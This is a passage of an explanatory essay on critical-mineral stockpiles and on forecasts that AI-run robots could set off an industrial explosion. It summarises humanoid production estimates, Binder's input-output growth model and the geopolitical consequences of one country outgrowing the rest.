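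Governments also store the wrong things. The US Geological Survey dropped helium from its list of critical minerals after 2018 because domestic supply looked secure (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Project Vault covers the minerals on that list (Foley & Lardner, *Trump Administration and Export-Import Bank Establish a $12B U.S. Strategic Critical Minerals*), so its $12 billion was not meant for helium, which ran short within weeks of the project's launch. The Energy Department added helium to a separate list in October, almost eight months into the war. Dropping helium was reasonable for the United States, the world's largest producer, but the decision overlooked the Asian fabs that make most of its chips.

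Another unexpected constraint was sulphuric acid, which refineries need to process copper, cobalt and rare earths. A stockpile of ore is not much use without it. Half of the world's seaborne trade in sulphur, which is used to make the acid, passes through the Strait of Hormuz. When sulphur ran short, China restricted acid exports in May 2026, and acid became the largest production cost for some minerals.

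Storing finished parts avoids this problem, but a magnet cut for one motor may not fit the next model. Rare earth oxide can become any kind of magnet, provided that someone outside China can process it. Planned output of metals, alloys and magnets outside China is only about a third of planned mining. Until that changes, a reserve for the first months of a cutoff should probably be mostly magnets and alloys, with oxide for plants still under construction.

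## Could AI and robots make factories grow much faster?

Factories need workers, and a country can't manufacture them. If AI could control robots well enough to do physical work, a country could build robots to staff its factories, and some researchers think industrial output could then double about once a year. For now, the robotics industry is small and depends on human workers.

### Growth led by people

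Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Counts for the first half of 2026 disagree. The head of a Chinese industry body said that China alone shipped more than 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total (廖 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu 2026) gives a figure little more than half as large. The research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. That leaves about 22,000 for the first half, which supports the lower count. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, and output will have doubled roughly every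 seven months.

*China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes China's dominance in humanoids to cheap hardware, a deep supply chain and state support. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Chinese humanoid shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). But *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) warns that production has run ahead of proven demand. Most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Industrial robot arms are worth their cost and sell about 570,000 a year, but annual sales take eight years to double.

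Denain and Rivière therefore ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand jumped at the end of 2027. They assume that humanoid production grows a little more slowly until then, doubling every nine months, and reaches 200,000 a year. Then they estimate output at the end of 2030 in two ways.

One estimate assumes that growth would speed up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, as it did in past demand shocks. Output that doubles every nine months grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and a similar shock would raise that factor to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years of such growth, production would reach roughly 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, rounded in the estimate to 10–30 million.

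The other estimate works from factories and parts, and comes out lower:

| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | What it would take |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Gear makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on schedule |
| Over 15 million | Things go unusually well, and the robots probably have simple hands |

Much of 2028 would go into building factories. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think China could build a robot factory in six to nine months at best, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months, so the United States could avoid much of this delay if it has spare plants.

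Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 staff. This estimate relies heavily on one small factory, RoboFab, which makes at most 500 humanoids a year. Its owner, Agility Robotics, hopes to raise that to 10,000. Even if the estimate is several times too low, a large country could find the workers.

Gears are a tighter limit. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, so each major joint needs a *precision reducer*, a gear unit that trades speed for strength. A typical humanoid uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers got the entire supply.

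That ceiling is based on today's output, which can grow. Making reducers doesn't require clean rooms, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a rush of demand could multiply it by 10 to 30. Dexterous hands would use up some of this growth. Tesla's Optimus has around 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied this design, each robot might need three times as many reducers. Today's supply would then be enough for only about 170,000 humanoids.

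### Robots that build robots

All these forecasts assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. Robot arms already help make other robots, and more capable machines could take over the remaining jobs, from mining ore to fitting gears. Each batch of robots could then build factories that make a larger batch. Together, the machines would have to be able to make more of every kind of machine among them, but no single robot would have to copy itself.

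Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides this process into three stages. The process would start later and move more slowly than rapid progress in AI software, because a company can run millions of copies of a new model almost immediately but would need years to make millions of robots.

In the *AI-directed human labour* stage, people still do the physical work, while AI systems plan production and coach workers through cameras and microphones. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could rise about tenfold. Better coaching would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and moving people who have lost desk jobs into manual work would double it again.

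The tripling looks too high. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that better management, research, computing and education could close only about a third of the productivity gap between good and average factories. The rest reflects things like location, pricing and errors in the data. Also, doubling the number of workers will double output only if they have enough materials and can get more machines or run the existing ones for longer.

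*Fully autonomous robot factories* come next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate their growth in two ways. The first compares the value that American manufacturing added in 2022, about $2.6 trillion, with the $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings it used (the note misprints both as billions). If all that added value were new equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one. The second calculates how soon a $100,000 robot would pay for itself. A robot working day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do so in five months, but the cost of quickly building new factories raises the doubling time to between one and two years. The main text gives a final figure of about a year and the appendix gives "a few years", so this is a guess at the order of magnitude.

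In the last stage, *nanotechnology*, tiny machines build almost anything, and their number doubles in days or weeks. The evidence comes from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that small, complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but not that anyone could design machines that do so and also make everything else an economy needs.

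Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate because robots will get cheaper with experience. Suppose the cost of a robot halves with every three doublings of production, which is about what a 20 percent learning curve implies. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. If this continued forever, the whole series would take six years, or ten if halving the cost took five doublings instead of three. Physical limits would have to stop it at some point, but nobody knows where.

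### Binder's calculation

Binder replaced these rough ratios with the US government's input-output tables, which record purchases between industries. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American planners later used it to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains the result for general readers, and the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* contains the full calculation for 398 industries. The calculation assumes that AI and robots can do every job a person can, but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

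An invented economy with two industries shows how it works. Each machine in the steelworks makes four tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in the machine shop makes two new machines a year, each from two tonnes of steel. If the economy has 100 machines, it grows fastest when it splits them equally between the two industries. Fifty produce 200 tonnes of steel, and the other fifty turn the steel into 100 new machines. If the new machines start work at the end of the year, the economy will have doubled in a year.

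With human labour, this growth soon stops. If each machine needs an operator and there are only 100 operators, the new machines stand idle. If labour is free, the new machines can run too, and the economy makes 200 more the following year. Robots cost money, but this need not slow growth much. If each new machine needs a robot that costs a tenth as much as the machine, the economy makes about 91 machines and their robots instead of 100 machines alone.

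For hundreds of industries, the same balance reads

*x = Ax + Dx + gBx*

where *x* lists the output of each industry, *A* gives the materials each uses up per unit of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment each needs per unit of yearly output. Binder solves for *g*, the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together when nobody consumes anything. The doubling time is 0.69/*g* years. With free labour and today's working hours, *g* is 0.61 a year, so output doubles in a little over a year.

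Binder then adds complications one at a time. These are the resulting doubling times in months:

| Each row adds to the ones above | Today's working hours | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost | 15 | 11 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 16 | 12 |
| Buildings and equipment take time to enter service | 18 | 14 |
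| People consume about half of output | 36 | 26 |

The robot estimate assumes a $30,000 body that works nearly all the time. If it replaces labor paid $30 an hour, it would save its purchase price in wages within six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, output would still double in 25 months at today's working hours, before accounting for the later complications.

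Doubling about once a year thus applies to an economy that consumes very little and already has the right mix of industries, which no country has. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of American output but would make up 17 percent in the mix that grows fastest. If 80 of the 100 machines in the invented economy have to keep making consumer goods, only the other 20 can start making new machines. They and the machines they add make 20 new ones in the first year, 40 in the second and 80 in the third, so the total goes from 100 to 120, 160 and 240. The first doubling takes about two and a half years, even though the growing part doubles every year.

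The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this reasoning to the real American economy, using energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. If the country reinvests half its output and new equipment takes six months to enter service, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. The first doubling would be much faster than the recent growth of China's electricity use but only a little faster than that of its generating capacity, while the second would have no recent precedent.

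Faster growth is possible if production methods change. Binder estimates doubling times of four to eight months for factories that have no offices, use cheaper and less durable equipment, and revive some old techniques that needed many workers but few machines. For example, a steel mill built to a 1947 design would make sense again if its workers were cheap robots. The estimate combines several uncertain estimates, and Binder trusts only some of them.

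### Mines, power and permits

A growing economy would have to mine poorer ores and build many more power stations. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output in Binder's model, so it can become much more expensive without slowing growth much. With factories running around the clock, *g* would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment per tonne. A commenter discussing *The Industrial Explosion* on the Alignment Forum adds that raw materials have not stopped growth before, and that more robots could dig more mines.

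Energy matters more. Building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil. The economy would double in about 18 months if it ran on solar panels and batteries, or about 17 if it ran on nuclear power, instead of 11. The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader's comment that this is not enough.

An input can be hard to expand even if it is a small share of total cost, as carmakers found when they couldn't get rare earth magnets. Input-output tables show how much equipment an industry needs, but not whether a single company makes the essential machine. Another reader suggested that chips could be this kind of bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that a country can compensate for long lead times by starting more fabs at once. But Binder had not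 studied chips in detail and accepted that a larger industry could hide a bottleneck. Chip supply is probably the weakest point in the forecast for the first few years, because new fabs take years to reach full output and depend on ASML's lithography machines.

The faster forecasts assume no delays from permits or other regulation, and construction as quick as the best recent examples. They estimate what would be physically possible if a government chose to remove those delays, without predicting that it will.

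### Delays and unwritten knowledge

A machine produces nothing while it is under construction, and this matters more the faster an economy grows. In an economy with one industry, the growth rate is

*g = k × e^(−gT)*

where *k* is the growth rate without delays and *T* is the average wait, in years, before new equipment starts work. If *k* is 1, output doubles in about eight months with no delay, 12 months with a half-year wait and 20 months with a two-year wait. Machines that are twice as productive would shorten the 20 months only to 14. At this point, a government would gain more from faster construction than from better machines.

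In Binder's full model, a two-year wait for buildings and a six-month wait for equipment increase the doubling time from 11 months to 18. The average wait is about half the construction time because most materials arrive after work has begun, so a factory that takes a year to build counts as a six-month delay.

Workers also know things that nobody has written down, which is why Raytheon needed retired employees to restart Stinger production. Davidson and Hadshar accept that far less recorded data exists about physical work than about office work, which is one reason they expect robots to lag behind other uses of AI. Their first stage would partly solve this, because the cameras and microphones that let an AI coach workers would also record what the workers do. Once one robot had learned a task, others could copy it. But the recordings would help only where people can still demonstrate the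 skill and their employer is willing to share it, and a company such as ASML would have good reason to refuse.

Robots might therefore be able to do most tasks but not all. Binder argues that this would delay growth less than it seems, because workers replaced by robots could move to the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. That is plausible if most adults can learn the remaining tasks, but much less so if few people can do them, as with adjusting a lithography machine.

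### Who would buy it, and who would allow it?

If people want only so many goods, companies have no reason to keep doubling output, an objection a reader raised in the comments on Binder's calculation. Binder replies that raising everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which allows for at least three doublings. People could still lack the money to buy those goods if robots had taken their jobs, so demand also depends on how governments distribute income. Military rivalry creates demand that doesn't depend on consumers, because each state has a reason to build as long as its rival is building.

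Weak demand could matter more at the start. Companies won't build a large robot industry before robots are useful, and China's manufacturers already make more humanoids than customers have proven uses for. A government could buy the surplus to keep production growing, much as it buys missiles to keep a production line open. But early robots would become obsolete quickly.

Voters may also resist automation, as many Americans already resist data centres. Binder expects regulation to slow automation but not stop it, because any state or country that allowed it would become much richer than those that didn't. That argument assumes a permissive country could obtain the robots, chips and AI models. While only a few countries control those, they could agree to hold back the others for some time, though each would be tempted to break the agreement.

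In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assessed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, is more sceptical. It predicts that AI will greatly speed up science and technology, but that growth will be orders of magnitude lower than in the explosive forecasts. Much of the disagreement is about whether full automation will happen. Binder's calculation can't settle that because it assumes automation.

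### The leader in AI may not be the leader in robots

In an economy that doubles every year, Binder notes, a two-year head start means four times the production. A larger industrial base can cancel this advantage. If a rival has *R* times as much useful industry and each doubling takes *d* years, the leader in AI needs a head start of

*d × log₂(R)* years

to draw level. Against a rival with twice the industry, one year is enough if output doubles annually. China makes 12 times as much steel as the United States, and by that crude measure the United States would need more than three and a half years. By most others the gap is smaller, and in chips the United States and its allies are far ahead. But few observers think American AI leads by more than months, so even a modest Chinese advantage in factories could outweigh it.

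Differences in growth rates matter even more over time. Suppose the United States starts two years early and has four times as much automated industry as China, but permits and local opposition slow its doubling time to two years. If China's industry doubles every year, it catches up in four years. Consumption has a similar effect. In Binder's example, two countries start out equal, but one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much.

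Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian states could reach human-level AI after their rivals and still expand industry faster. Such governments can more easily clear land, suspend permit requirements and hold down consumption. But this doesn't guarantee faster useful growth, because they can also waste enormous resources on the wrong factories.

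Industry matters even to a country whose AI is far superior. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI that designs a complete defence against nuclear missiles. They write that the speed of building it "may still rely on a nation's preexisting industrial capacity". Even with an AI's design, building a better Patriot interceptor would still require seekers, rocket motors and test equipment. If energy output takes about four years to double, existing factories and stored weapons would set the limits for most of that time. Robot factories would therefore be unlikely to decide an AI contest that ended within two years.

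### Could one country outgrow the rest?

If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output never change. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, points out that this is no longer true if growth accelerates with size. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

where *Y₀* is an economy's starting output and *k* sets the pace. Take two economies of 60 and 40 that don't trade or share technology, and set *k* at 1/600:

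| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger one's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output in year 10, so it can describe only part of any real expansion. It still shows how a country could become dominant without attacking anyone.

A country would need more than half of world output to do this, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it instead. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. These shares measure the value of all goods and services, including haircuts and legal advice, so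 a country's share of machine tools, metals and electricity would be a better guide to how fast it could build robots. China would do much better on that measure.

The most convincing objection is that technology spreads. Other countries can take apart a robot or train their own AI on a rival's answers, which is easier than inventing them. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to foreign factories, since most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. German workers could use instructions from Californian AI to build robots in German plants, and Germany would end up with many of them. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if its government made a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. That would mean blocking some of its own companies' most profitable sales.

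One commenter on Davidson's argument thinks that the spread of technology would slow down by itself. Engineers now spread it by changing jobs, talking or spying, but AI systems would replace them and should be easier to keep from leaking secrets. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

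Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that sees another about to gain overwhelming power will be tempted to act first, through cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes on data centres. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against it, so such fears don't always lead to an attack. An industrial expansion would give rivals more warning than a software breakthrough, because factories and power stations take years to build and are visible by satellite. The temptation to strike would be greatest early on, when there were only a few gear plants or fabs to hit. An attack would achieve much less once thousands of sites could replace one another's output.
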